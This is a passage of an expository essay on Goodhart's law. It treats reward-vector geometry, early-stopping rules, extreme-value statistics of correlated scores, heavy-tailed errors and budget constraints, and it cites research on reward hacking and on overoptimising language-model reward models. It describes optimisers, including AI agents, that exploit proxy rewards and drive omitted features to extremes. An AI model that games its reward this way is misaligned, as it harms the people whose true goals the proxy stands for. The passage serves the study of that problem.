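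Some parts of a reward vector, such as a constant added to every entry, do not affect the ranking of policies. Karwowski and colleagues remove them by projecting each reward vector onto the space in which the polytope lies, then measure the angle between the projected vectors. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in 2022. A pair of rewards is unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. If the available policies include an open region of the polytope, two rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial, because when their weight vectors are at an angle, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set of policies is finite, every reward has a non-trivial,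 unhackable alternative that is not equivalent to it, provided that the policies' occupancies do not all lie on one line. (The 2026 paper corrects the original statement of this theorem.) With finitely many policies, as with finitely many corners, the weights can differ somewhat without creating a conflict.

### How the true reward starts to fall

Karwowski and colleagues look at steepest ascent, which always moves in the feasible direction that raises u fastest. From a point inside the polytope, it moves in the direction of u's weights. If the angle between u and v is less than 90 degrees, v rises too. When the path reaches a wall, it continues along the wall in the direction of u's weights projected onto the wall, and this may lower v.

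The same thing happens on a small scale with the flats. Suppose the agent starts with an even lottery over all six, which has an average size of 5 and an average quiet of 0, so the tenant's utility is 5. He shifts the odds to increase the average size as directly as possible. The tenant's utility rises with it until the lottery reaches the wall between the Courtyard and the High Street flat, at size 8 and quiet 0, where it is 8. From there, the agent can increase size only by moving along the wall towards the High Street flat. Quiet then falls by three units for each unit of size gained, so the tenant's utility drops from 8 to 6.

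v can fall along a wall only if θ, the angle between u and v, is greater than β, the angle between u and the wall's outward normal (the arrow that points straight out of the polytope). The sliding direction is 90 − β degrees from u, so it is at most 90 − β + θ degrees from v, and it lowers v only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. For the wall between the two flats, β is 18.4 degrees and θ, the angle between the tenant and the agent, is 45 degrees, so the condition is met.

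The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the direction in which v tilts away from the agent's utility function also matters. If a tenant liked noise as much as size, their utility function would be 45 degrees from the agent's on the other side, and their utility would rise from 8 to 12 along the same wall.

Each new stretch of the path gains less u per unit of distance than the one before, so β keeps shrinking and an ever smaller angle between u and v is enough to make v fall. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that a fall becomes more likely the further the optimisation goes. Their conclusion assumes that real training roughly follows steepest ascent. A commenter on their blog post about the paper, which is also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that training large language models by reinforcement learning is anything like this.

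### A drop in 19.3 per cent of cases

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such falls occur in small simulated worlds. These were square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where the machine could slip, worlds with random transitions between up to 512 states, and branching trees. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.99.

For each world, they drew two random reward functions and set a random share of the entries to zero. One became v, and the proxies were ten blends of the form (1 − t) × v + t × the other reward. They then trained policies on each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure, using two methods that start from nearly random behaviour and gradually make it less random.

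In 19.3 per cent of the resulting 30,400 data points, v was lower at full pressure than at some earlier level. The researchers call this "a common (albeit not universal) phenomenon". How to interpret the percentage depends on several design choices.

Blending has the most direct effect, because it determines how many proxies are close to the true reward v. If the two original rewards are perpendicular and equally long, a proxy a tenth of the way from v to the other reward is only 6 degrees from v, and one halfway is 45 degrees from it. The drop increased with the angle (correlation 0.29), so a different spacing of the blends would give a different percentage.

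The researchers expected the blends to span a wide range of angles because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In most of their worlds, however, the rewards are positive in terminal states and negative elsewhere. Two such vectors have matching signs, and their raw cosine is about 0.75 before any entries are set to zero. If the zeros fall independently, zeroing a tenth of the entries lowers the cosine to about 0.68, and zeroing nine tenths lowers it to about 0.08. The angles that matter also depend on the projection, which removes some of what the vectors share, such as a penalty common to every state, so they may be wider than these figures suggest.

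The mix of worlds also matters, because drops were more frequent in some types of world than in others, and about a third of the data points come from the worlds with random transitions. The number of states made no detectable difference in a separate set of runs. More dimensions did not make drops more severe, at least when the rewards were random.

A drop of any size counts towards the 19.3 per cent, and most were small. In the separate runs, the fitted average was around 2 to 3 per cent of the range between the worst and the best policy. A policy can lose that much from its peak and still be far better than the random behaviour it started from. A run with no drop can also end at a poor policy if v levels off early. The percentage therefore does not measure how often u and v have different optima or how much value u's optimum retains.

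Deliberately chosen proxies do much worse than random blends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a true linear reward and picks a policy from the worst quarter. It then adds the same bonus to the three transitions that this policy visits most, making the bonus large enough that the proxy's own optimum also falls in the worst quarter. The three resulting proxies had optima at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true reward. Changing three weights was enough to move the weight vector into the normal cone of a bad corner. The researchers designed these proxies as hard cases for a method of repairing rewards, so the results don't measure how often such proxies arise by accident.

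Commenters on the blog post objected more broadly. One called drawing reward functions uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption". Another argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. For example, the British bounty for dead snakes was not a slightly tilted version of what the British wanted. It worked tolerably well while people responded in ordinary ways, but stopped working entirely once they began to farm snakes.

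The geometry can include this case if breeding snakes for the bounty is treated as one more feature, with a large positive weight in u and a negative one in v. The angle over the full polytope is then wide, but an observer who sees only ordinary behaviour cannot measure it, because the feature is always zero in that behaviour. The objection therefore applies less to the explanation of why v falls than to any remedy that requires knowing the angle in advance.

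### Stopping before the corner

The remedy that Karwowski and colleagues propose has exactly this requirement. It needs an upper bound θ on the angle between u and v. As the optimisation proceeds, one keeps track of how much u rises per unit of distance travelled, and stops when

gain in u per unit of distance < sin(θ) × length of u's weight vector

Below this threshold, the path is more than 90 − θ degrees from u, so at least one v within the bound would fall along it. In the flats example, sliding towards the High Street gains 0.32 units of size per unit of distance. If the agent knows only that the tenant's utility is within 45 degrees of his own, the threshold is 0.71, and he stops at the wall with the tenant's utility at 8. If he knows it is within 15 degrees, the threshold is 0.26, and he can safely go on.

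The rule prevented a drop in every test. It also gave up a good deal of true reward, because it stops as soon as any possible v would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. (The tenant who liked noise would have been left with 8 instead of 12.)

| World | Average true reward lost by stopping early | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% |
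| Grids | 30% | 21% |
| Grids with a free path to the goal | 41% | 37% |
| Cliffs | 44% | 43% |

Stopping early increased true reward in some runs and lost almost all of it in others. If the assumed bound on the angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as without a stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues also outline a less wasteful version. When the rule would stop, the machine obtains a better estimate of v, with a smaller bound on the angle, and continues. They prove that this process ends at v's optimum if the bounds shrink to zero.

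More recent papers limit the optimiser in other ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. Its method estimates how often the current policy visits each state and action compared with a reference policy, works out the least favourable reward that fits the correlation, trains the policy on that reward, and repeats. Correlation is easier to measure than the angle over the whole polytope, but it depends on the reference policy.

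*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) limits how far a policy may move from its starting point. If the gap between proxy and true reward is bounded by a known function of that distance, then the farthest reachable distance caps the gap that any reachable policy can exploit. The actual gap may be well below this cap, since a policy can travel a long way without entering a region where the proxy is wrong. As with the angle, someone still has to determine how large the errors can be at each distance.

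*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) limits the optimiser's capability instead. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The flats example has the same pattern, since size was a good enough guide for the tenant as long as the agent could not get past the wall.

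## Choosing the best of many options when two scores are correlated

People often choose from a list, as when a manager hires one of 100 applicants or a donor picks one of 1,000 charities. Suppose each option has a u score and a v score, and the chooser takes the option with the highest u. Its v score depends on the correlation ρ, the length of the list, and how the scores behave at their extremes.

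### Why the tails come apart

Tall people have an advantage at basketball, but the best players are not the tallest people. In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis (2014) gives similar examples: the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best, and the richest people tend to be clever but not the cleverest. A hidden trade-off could explain any one of these cases. For example, extreme height might reduce a player's agility. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but he argues that the pattern is too widespread to depend on them.

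His own explanation is a picture of two correlated scores plotted against each other. The points roughly fill a tilted ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is higher. An ellipse has no sharp tip, so its rightmost point is not its highest point. If both scores have the same spread and the ellipse extends a distance c from its centre in each direction, the rightmost point is at (c, ρc) and the highest is at (ρc, c). At the rightmost point, v is therefore ρ times its maximum. The ball gave the same answer because plotting u against v for every point of a ball produces exactly this ellipse.

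The ellipse is a line of equal density, so points can fall outside it, and a real sample may not fill it. When the sample is small or the correlation is very strong, the same point can easily be both the rightmost and the highest. Lewis mentions that one of his scatter plots has such a point.

He also gives a toy model without any trade-off. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. By his estimate, for every 10 people who are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 10 should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3.0. Adding the two traits gives 5.5 for the first person and 6.0 for the second, so the richest person probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group. Gwern (2016), in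 *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, compares ways to work out how far the best of a normal sample lies above the mean.

Intelligence is still a good guide to wealth in this model. The average person at +4 is richer than the average person at +3. Lewis advises betting on the option with the highest score, even though it is probably not the best one.

The cosine of the angle between two scores is their correlation. Lewis's essay mistakenly equates it with R², the square of the correlation. At 60 degrees the correlation is 0.5, so someone 4 standard deviations above average on one score will on average be 2 above on the other, as Lewis writes. But the first score then accounts for a quarter of the variance in the second, not half.

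Scott Alexander extended the idea to moral concepts in 2018. He argued that moral theories that agree about charity and theft recommend completely different futures when people take them to extremes. He doubted that the ellipse fits this case, because the ideal future under one theory can be abominable under another, not just second best.

### The Gaussian rule

Suppose there are N options whose scores u and v are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As with the weights on the cube, v then splits into a part that follows u and an independent part:

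v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) w

Picking the option with the highest u uses no information about w, so the w of the chosen option is 0 on average. Hence

expected v at u's optimum = ρ × expected maximum of u

Because u and v have the same distribution, they have the same expected maximum. The option with the highest u therefore has an expected v equal to ρ times the expected maximum of v, however many options there are.

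The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of options, N. It is 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and about 6.45 for ten billion, and it never exceeds √(2 ln N). The gap between the best available v and the v of the option with the highest u grows in proportion to this maximum, which is why the extremes seem to move apart even though the fraction of the best v achieved stays the same.

Results for a single list can differ widely from the average. With 100 options and ρ = 0.5, the option with the highest u scores on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean on v, give or take 0.9, and it falls below the mean about 8 per cent of the time. With a million options, that chance drops to about 0.3 per cent. In the Gaussian case, searching more options makes a below-average score on v less likely.

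The options can also be correlated with each other. A Gaussian random function assigns a random height to every point of the feasible set, so that the heights at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Its covariance structure describes how much the height varies at each point and how closely the heights at different points are related. Let u and w be independent Gaussian random functions with mean 0 and the same covariance structure, and define v by the formula above. Then v has that structure too. The location of u's optimum depends only on u, so w again averages 0 there, and the expected v at that point is ρ times the expected maximum of v.

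This works for any fixed feasible set on which the functions have maxima, including a list, a ball, a cube or an irregular polytope. Linear functions with normally distributed weights are Gaussian random functions, which is why the cube with 100 features also gave an average retained value close to ρ. Gaussian random functions can also have many separate peaks.

The condition that both functions have the same covariance structure matters, though. Suppose 10,000 options have a normally distributed v with standard deviation 1, and u is v plus an independent error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for 9,900 of the options and 3 for the other 100. Over the whole list, ρ is 0.92, but the option with the highest u almost always comes from the 100 with the larger error. Its u is about 7.9, and since v accounts for only a tenth of the variance of u among those 100 options, its expected v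 is about 0.79. The best v on the list is about 3.85, so the retained value is about 0.2 instead of 0.92.

### How often one option wins on both scores

The chance that the same option has both the highest u and the highest v depends on N. If the options are independent and the scores are jointly normal, we can estimate this chance roughly with a short calculation.

1. Let t be the score that an option exceeds with probability 1/N. For a normal distribution, exp(−t²/2) is then roughly 1/N.
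2. To win on both scores, an option needs a u and a v of about t or more. The joint density at (t, t) is proportional to exp(−t²/(1 + ρ)), which is roughly N^(−2/(1+ρ)).
3. Any of the N options could do this, so the chance is roughly N × N^(−2/(1+ρ)), or

chance of the same winner ≈ N^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ))

The exponent is −1/3 for ρ = 0.5 and −1/19 for ρ = 0.9. A more careful calculation adds a constant and a factor that shrinks like a power of ln N. For a million options, the formula without these corrections gives 1 per cent for ρ = 0.5 and 48 per cent for ρ = 0.9, whereas numerical integration gives about 0.4 per cent and 20 per cent.

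| Options | Expected best v | Expected v of u's winner, ρ = 0.5 | Same winner, ρ = 0.5 | Expected v of u's winner, ρ = 0.9 | Same winner, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 11% | 2.26 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 4% | 2.92 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.4% | 4.38 | 20% |

The option that scores highest on u can still rank very high on v, even if it isn't the best by v. With a million options and ρ = 0.9, it typically ranks around 7th on v. With ρ = 0.5, it ranks around 8,000th, which is still in the top 1 per cent.

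Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that if u and v are jointly normal with any correlation ρ below 1, the chance that an option in the top fraction p by u is also in the top fraction p by v falls to zero as p shrinks. In the statistics of extreme values, this property is called asymptotic independence. At ρ = 0.5, the chance is about 13 per cent for the top hundredth and 0.4 per cent for the top millionth.

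Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn modeled the speed of this fall in 1996. In their model, the chance that both scores are in their top fraction p is roughly p^(1/η), where η is 1/2 for independent scores and (1 + ρ)/2 for jointly normal ones. This gives the exponent above.

As the number of options N grows, the chance that the same option wins on both scores falls to zero, but much more slowly than 1/N, which is the chance for unrelated scores. For a million options and ρ = 0.5, the chance is about 4,000 times as large as 1/N. Some readers have mistakenly taken asymptotic independence to mean that the chance falls to 1/N, as the 2026 blog post *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* claims.

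The formula, unlike the Gaussian rule, also assumes that the options are independent. The corners of a cube are far from independent, because two corners that differ in a single minor feature have almost the same score. That creates many near-ties, so the two scores have the same winner less often. For 100 features and ρ = 0.9, the chance of a shared winner was 2 in 10 million. For the same number of independent options it would be about 1 per cent, with nearly the same retained value.

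### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions have very thin tails, and the results change when the tails are thicker. Suppose u = v + error, with the error independent of v. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model optimisation by keeping only the options whose u is at least some threshold t, then raising t without limit. They prove that the expected v of these options returns to the average of v, as if nobody had optimised anything, under three conditions (besides independence):

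- v has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. For two independent draws of the error, the chance that their sum exceeds x, divided by the chance that a single draw does, tends to 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum is huge, one huge draw is almost always responsible.
- The tail of v is sufficiently lighter than that of the error. For some p > 1, tᵖ × P(v > t) / P(error > t) tends to 0.

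A normal v with a power-law error meets all three.

A second theorem covers errors with light tails, such as normal errors. If P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) tends to 0, and v has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the expected v grows without limit as t rises. The theorem does not give the fraction of the best available v that the chooser gets. With normal scores and ρ = 0.1, the expected v is only a tenth of the maximum, even though it grows without limit.

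The two theorems differ because of how much an extra unit of v helps an option pass a high threshold. An option that needs an error of 10 to reach the threshold would need only 9 if it had one more unit of v. If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so the options that get through strongly tend to have high v. If the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x³, the extra unit makes success only 1.37 times as likely. When the required error is 1,000, the extra unit makes success just 0.3 per cent more likely, and the options that get through score hardly higher on v than a random sample.

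An exponentially distributed error falls between these cases, because an extra unit of v multiplies the chance of passing the threshold by the same factor at every threshold. If v is normal with standard deviation 1, the expected v levels off as the threshold rises.

The next table compares the three kinds of error for a million options. In each case, v is normal with standard deviation 1, ρ is 0.9 and the expected best v is 4.86.

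| Distribution of the error | Expected v of u's winner | Share of the expected best v |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.38 | 0.90 |
| Exponential | 2.06 | 0.42 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (power-law tails) | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the winner typically has an error of around 30, far more than v could contribute. A correlation of 0.9 is not enough to determine which row applies.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, which rate a language model's answers as a substitute for human judgement. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 strings generated by a language model. Most results looked light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with very high scores and found none extreme enough to cause the problem.

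This evidence is somewhat indirect because it concerns the scores rather than the errors, and the sample is too small to show what happens one time in a billion. Experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023 also showed that optimising such scores too hard does lower quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were light-tailed but not independent of v.

### A correlation that changes sign

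A reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that the points in the top right corner of a scatter plot, cut off along a diagonal, can show a negative correlation. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Selecting points by u alone has a milder effect when the scores are normal. Within the top 1 per cent by u, the correlation of u and v is about 0.54 if ρ is 0.9 and about 0.18 if ρ is 0.5. The correlation shrinks towards zero for smaller slices but never changes sign.

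With heavy-tailed errors, the correlation between u and v can change sign among the options that score highest on u. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider a v that is uniform between 0 and 1 and an independent power-law error whose density falls like x^(−β), with β above 3. They prove that the correlation is negative among the top-scoring options by u when that group is a small enough fraction of the total.

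This happens because, under a power law, the larger the error an option needs to reach the threshold, the further it overshoots on average. If an option needs an error of x and reaches the threshold, its error exceeds x by about x/(β − 2) on average. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 2, options with v = 0 that clear the threshold do so by 1.33 on average, while options with v = 1 clear it by only 0.67. The options with the lowest v therefore tend to have the highest u within the slice.

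El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law and describe further optimisation as harmful. In their numerical example, the expected v rises, then falls sharply back to its original average. Optimising further is therefore worse than stopping earlier, but no worse than choosing at random.

An independent error can never make the expected result worse than a random choice, whatever its tails. Raising an option's v while leaving everything else unchanged cannot reduce its chance of having the highest u. Selection by u therefore favours high v, though the advantage can become vanishingly small, so the expected retained value can fall to 0 but not below it.

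They also give a rule of thumb that selection can become counterproductive once the chosen fraction is smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1). For ρ = 0.9, this would mean never choosing fewer than the top 49 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from assuming a bounded v and a power-law error. A manager with normally distributed scores and ρ = 0.9 who followed it would lose most of the possible gain, because the top 49 per cent by u average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean by v, while the single best of 100 by u averages 2.26.

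### Errors that depend on the true value

The optimum of u can be worse on average than a random choice only if the size of the error depends on v. It did in the example of the flats, since the largest ones were also noisy, and in the traffic simulator with its blocked ramps.

Dependence between v and the error can eliminate the whole gain even when it looks harmless. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, v is normal with standard deviation 1. Options with v between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of v, and ρ is about 0.52. But a very high u almost always comes from a mediocre option with a large positive error, because a very high v is much rarer. As the threshold rises, the expected v falls to 0.

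The loss can also be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of v, but its tail is thicker when v is lower. The highest values of u then come from the worst options, because their errors have the thickest tails, and the expected v falls towards minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence. In the first, v and the error are jointly normal with any covariance, provided that v has the larger variance. They prove that the expected v still grows in proportion to the threshold, while the correlation within the top slice falls to zero. They call this "benign" because only the correlation is lost. The correlation within a slice is therefore a poor warning sign, since it falls to zero both here, where v keeps rising, and in the power-law case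 above, where the whole gain disappears.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, v follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows a power law but tends to be largest when v is close to 0. As the threshold rises, the expected v falls to 0, its lowest possible value. They use the term "strong Goodhart's law" only for this result, so the term describes a worse outcome in their paper than in the earlier one.

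This can be hard to notice. For example, if the smallest possible error is 0.1 and its density falls like 1/x⁴, then ρ is above 0.99. Among 100,000 options, the one with the highest u usually also has the highest v, or close to it, at about 12. Among a billion options, the one with the highest u has an error of roughly 100 and a v of a few billionths, which is among the very lowest.

The paper also reports that v falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is true for a given rise in the threshold, but lighter tails also make high thresholds harder to reach. As the number of options searched, N, grows, v falls like 1/N for any power-law exponent.

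El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommendation system shows something similar on a small scale. The system adjusts its recommendations to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. Its designers misjudge the user's susceptibility to this drift, so the satisfaction they predict, u, differs from the satisfaction the user gets, v. Over 100,000 random settings of the system's step size, u and v had a correlation of 0.8. The step size with the highest v was 0.31, where v was 56,539. The step size with the highest u was 0.19, where v was 986, less than 2% of its highest value. The researchers present the model as suggestive, not as evidence about real platforms.

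### Tails that stay together

Heavy tails can also make the optima coincide more often than you would expect from ρ. This depends on whether the extreme values come from v or from the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if v and the error are independent and both follow power laws, the correlation within the top slice tends to 1 when v has the heavier tail.

For example, suppose the chance that v exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1, and the error is normal and large enough to make ρ 0.5. Among a million options, the best v is around 100 and typically leads the second best by about 20, while the error has a standard deviation of only 1.5. The same option is best on both scores about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for normal scores with the same ρ. If charities differ this much in effectiveness and the errors in evaluating them are normal, even a rather poor evaluation would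 usually find the best one.

Two scores u and v have upper tail dependence if the chance that an option in the top fraction p by u is also in the top fraction p by v does not approach zero as p shrinks. The chance that the same option ranks first on both scores then does not approach zero either, however many options there are. A heavy-tailed cause that affects both scores can produce this dependence if it outweighs everything that affects only one of them. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* suggests that success can also spread from one field to another, as when Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding titles led to films and his films to politics. The mechanism is plausible, but a list of famous people chosen because they succeeded several times is weak evidence of how common it is.

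Cohen, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2020), in *Heavy-tailed distributions, correlations, kurtosis and Taylor's Law of fluctuation scaling*, study distributions so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. They prove, among other results, that if one quantity is a multiple of a variable with such a distribution plus light-tailed noise, the sample correlation between the two tends to 1 as the sample grows.

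But two heavy-tailed scores do not always have their extremes in common. Cohen and colleagues also take two correlated normal variables, raise each to a power greater than one and use the reciprocals as scores. Each score is huge when its normal variable is very close to zero, but the two variables are rarely that close to zero at the same time. The sample correlation between the scores tends to 0 as the sample grows, unless the normal variables are perfectly correlated. If the normal variables have a correlation of 0.9, the chance that one of N options is best on both scores is about 2.3/N, compared with 1/N for unrelated scores.

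## How a fixed budget can turn correlation into opposition

Households, companies and governments all divide a limited amount of money, time or material among competing uses. Such a limit can make two utility functions that agree almost perfectly over typical outcomes conflict completely at the maximum, even without heavy tails or specially chosen weights.

### One hundred goods

Suppose an outcome lists the amounts spent on 100 goods. No amount can be negative, and their total can be at most 1. The utility function u is the sum of the first 50 amounts, and v is the sum of the other 50. No good has a nonzero weight in both functions, so the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors is 0.

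For the reference distribution, draw the total T uniformly between 0 and 1, then divide it at random, with every division among the 100 goods equally likely. If S is the share that goes to the first 50 goods,

u = T × S

v = T × (1 − S)

T has a mean of 1/2, a variance of 1/12 and a mean square of 1/3. S has a mean of 1/2 by symmetry. Each good's share has a variance of 99/1,010,000, and any two shares have a covariance of −1/1,010,000, because a larger share for one good leaves less for the others. Adding 50 variances and 50 × 49 covariances gives S a variance of 1/404. Its standard deviation is about 0.05, so the first 50 goods nearly always get between 40 and 60 per cent of the total.

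The covariance of u and v has a positive part, which comes from differences in the total, and a negative part, which comes from differences in how it is divided:

covariance = (variance of T)/4 − (mean square of T) × (variance of S) = 1/48 − 1/1,212

The variances of u and v are equal, and each is the sum of the same two numbers, 1/48 + 1/1,212. Hence

ρ = (1/48 − 1/1,212) / (1/48 + 1/1,212) = 97/105, or about 0.92

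For n goods, with half of them in each function, the same calculation gives ρ = (n − 3)/(n + 5). This is 0.992 for 1,000 goods and tends to 1 as n grows. With more goods, random divisions become more even, so u and v both get closer to half the total.

To maximise u, one spends the whole budget on the first 50 goods. Then u is 1 and v is 0, the lowest value it can take. The average of v is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and its maximum is 1, so

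retained value = (0 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = −1/3

The retained value stays at −1/3 however many goods there are, even as the correlation approaches 1.

Someone choosing from a list of random outcomes would have trouble noticing the conflict. Among 100 outcomes, the one with the highest u has a v of about 0.4 on average, compared with 0.25 for all outcomes, because a high u usually means a large total. Among a million, the figure is about 0.29. The v of the top outcome doesn't typically fall below the overall average until the list has several hundred million outcomes, because random divisions are almost never lopsided enough to bring it that low. An optimiser that can set the amounts directly, however, will choose the most lopsided division without having to find it in a random list.

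### Acquisition and allocation

Biologists met the same puzzle in animals. Reproduction and survival are often positively correlated across individuals, even though an animal that puts more energy into reproduction has less left for survival. In 1986, Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained this by separating acquisition (how much of a resource an animal gets) from allocation (how it divides what it gets). The correlation is positive when animals differ a lot in acquisition and little in allocation, because the well-fed ones do better at both, and negative when they differ mainly in allocation.

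Household spending works the same way. Richer families tend to have both bigger houses and bigger cars, but on a given income, a family that spends more on its house has less left for its car. Surveying many families would not reveal how one family's car budget changes when that family spends as much as it can on its house.

In the example with 100 goods, variation in T is acquisition and variation in S is allocation. With T uniform between 0 and 1, u and v are positively correlated whenever the standard deviation of S is below 0.25, and it is only about 0.05. The picture changes if one looks only at outcomes with large totals:

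| Range of the total | Correlation of u and v |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 to 1 | −0.83 |
| exactly 1 | −1 |

This is Berkson's paradox again, produced by selecting on a sum. If a university admits applicants whose mathematics and writing scores add up to roughly the same number, the best mathematicians it admits will tend to be its weaker writers, even if the two skills are positively correlated among applicants. Looking only at large totals T = u + v has the same effect. Maximising u also pushes the total up to its limit, and from then on u can rise only if v falls.

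The six flats showed the same pattern, with agreement across the whole market and conflict among the three largest.

The correlation depends heavily on the reference distribution. If every feasible outcome is equally likely, T is almost always close to 1, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional set lies near its outer boundary. The correlation and the retained value are then both −50/51, or about −0.98. The feasible set and both utility functions are unchanged, but the conflict now shows up in the correlation. Ordinary experience includes rich and poor households, and years of boom and recession, so it is often closer to the other reference distribution, which hides the conflict.

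### What happens to the features a proxy omits

Russell warned that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that this is not obviously true if the objective only requires the variables it includes to take plausible values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of Russell's claim for proxies that always increase with every feature they include.

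In the model, an outcome has L features, and each feature i has a minimum value bᵢ. Resources are limited, so an outcome is feasible only if a cost function C is at most 0. C is continuous and rises with every feature, so more of any feature uses more resources. The true utility v also rises with every feature. The proxy u includes only J of the features, with J less than L, and rises with each of those.

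A machine starts at some feasible outcome and changes it gradually. It can take any route along which u eventually approaches the highest feasible value. The first theorem is that if the outcome settles at a point, every omitted feature is at its floor there.

To prove this, suppose some omitted feature were still above its floor at the final point. Lowering it slightly would leave u unchanged but free some resources. Using those resources to increase a feature included in u would raise u, so the point would not have been u's maximum.

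The argument works only if lowering a feature always frees resources. This fails on the ball, where lowering a score below 0 uses up more of the limit. That is why maximising advertising revenue and engagement left the recommendation service's other two scores at 0, the middle of their range. The theorem applies to this service only if the scores cannot fall below 0, which would make 0 their minimum.

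Suppose the service starts with advertising revenue and engagement at 2 each, and diversity and community well-being at 6 each, so the sum, v, is 16. If the machine raises the first two scores equally and, once it reaches the limit, lowers the other two equally, v rises to its maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to their floor of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and find that v eventually drops below its starting value whichever pair of scores the proxy counts.

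The two researchers acknowledge that driving a feature to its minimum may still be harmless. In the example with 100 goods, suppose v were the sum of all 100 amounts instead of only the last 50. Maximising the sum of the first 50 would still reduce the others to zero, but v would be 1, its highest possible value. The goods would be perfect substitutes, so it would not matter which ones the money was spent on.

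### When the damage has no limit

A second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Ignoring the floors for now, the set of outcomes that satisfy the resource limit and have v of at least x must be compact for every utility level x. This means that each set includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction, so changing an outcome far enough in one direction eventually breaks the resource limit or brings v below x.

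If compactness holds, then for any such proxy, any omitted feature and any utility level x, there is some threshold for that feature's floor. If the floor is below the threshold, maximising the proxy eventually takes v to x or lower. The reasoning resembles that of the first theorem:

1. Among the outcomes with v of at least x, compactness guarantees that there is one where u is highest.
2. Starting there, lower an omitted feature and spend the freed resources on a feature that u counts. If the floor is low enough to allow this, u rises.
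3. The new outcome has a higher u than any outcome with v of at least x. An optimiser that gets close enough to u's maximum must therefore end up with v below x.

The researchers also prove the converse. If compactness fails, some proxy has a route to its maximum along which v does not fall permanently below some level.

Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of a feature adds less utility or uses more of the budget than the last. It fails for a linear budget with a linear utility function, because one feature can be traded for another at a constant rate without limit. Whether a proxy is safe then depends on which proxy is chosen. Suppose x + y can be at most 5 and v = x + 2y. The proxy u = y has the same optimum as v wherever the floors are. Maximizing the proxy u = x pushes y down to its floor b, where v is 5 + b, so a lower floor means a greater loss.

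### Neth's objections

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when maximising a proxy does harm.

The condition is too weak because it ignores the lowest values the features can take, and the loss depends on those values. In Neth's example, the two features are happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and v = x + y. Compactness holds because each additional unit of a feature uses more of the resource than the last.

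The best outcome for v has equal amounts of both features, so 2ˣ = 10, x = y = 3.32 and v = 6.64. Someone who values only happiness lowers beauty to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so happiness and v are both 4.25.

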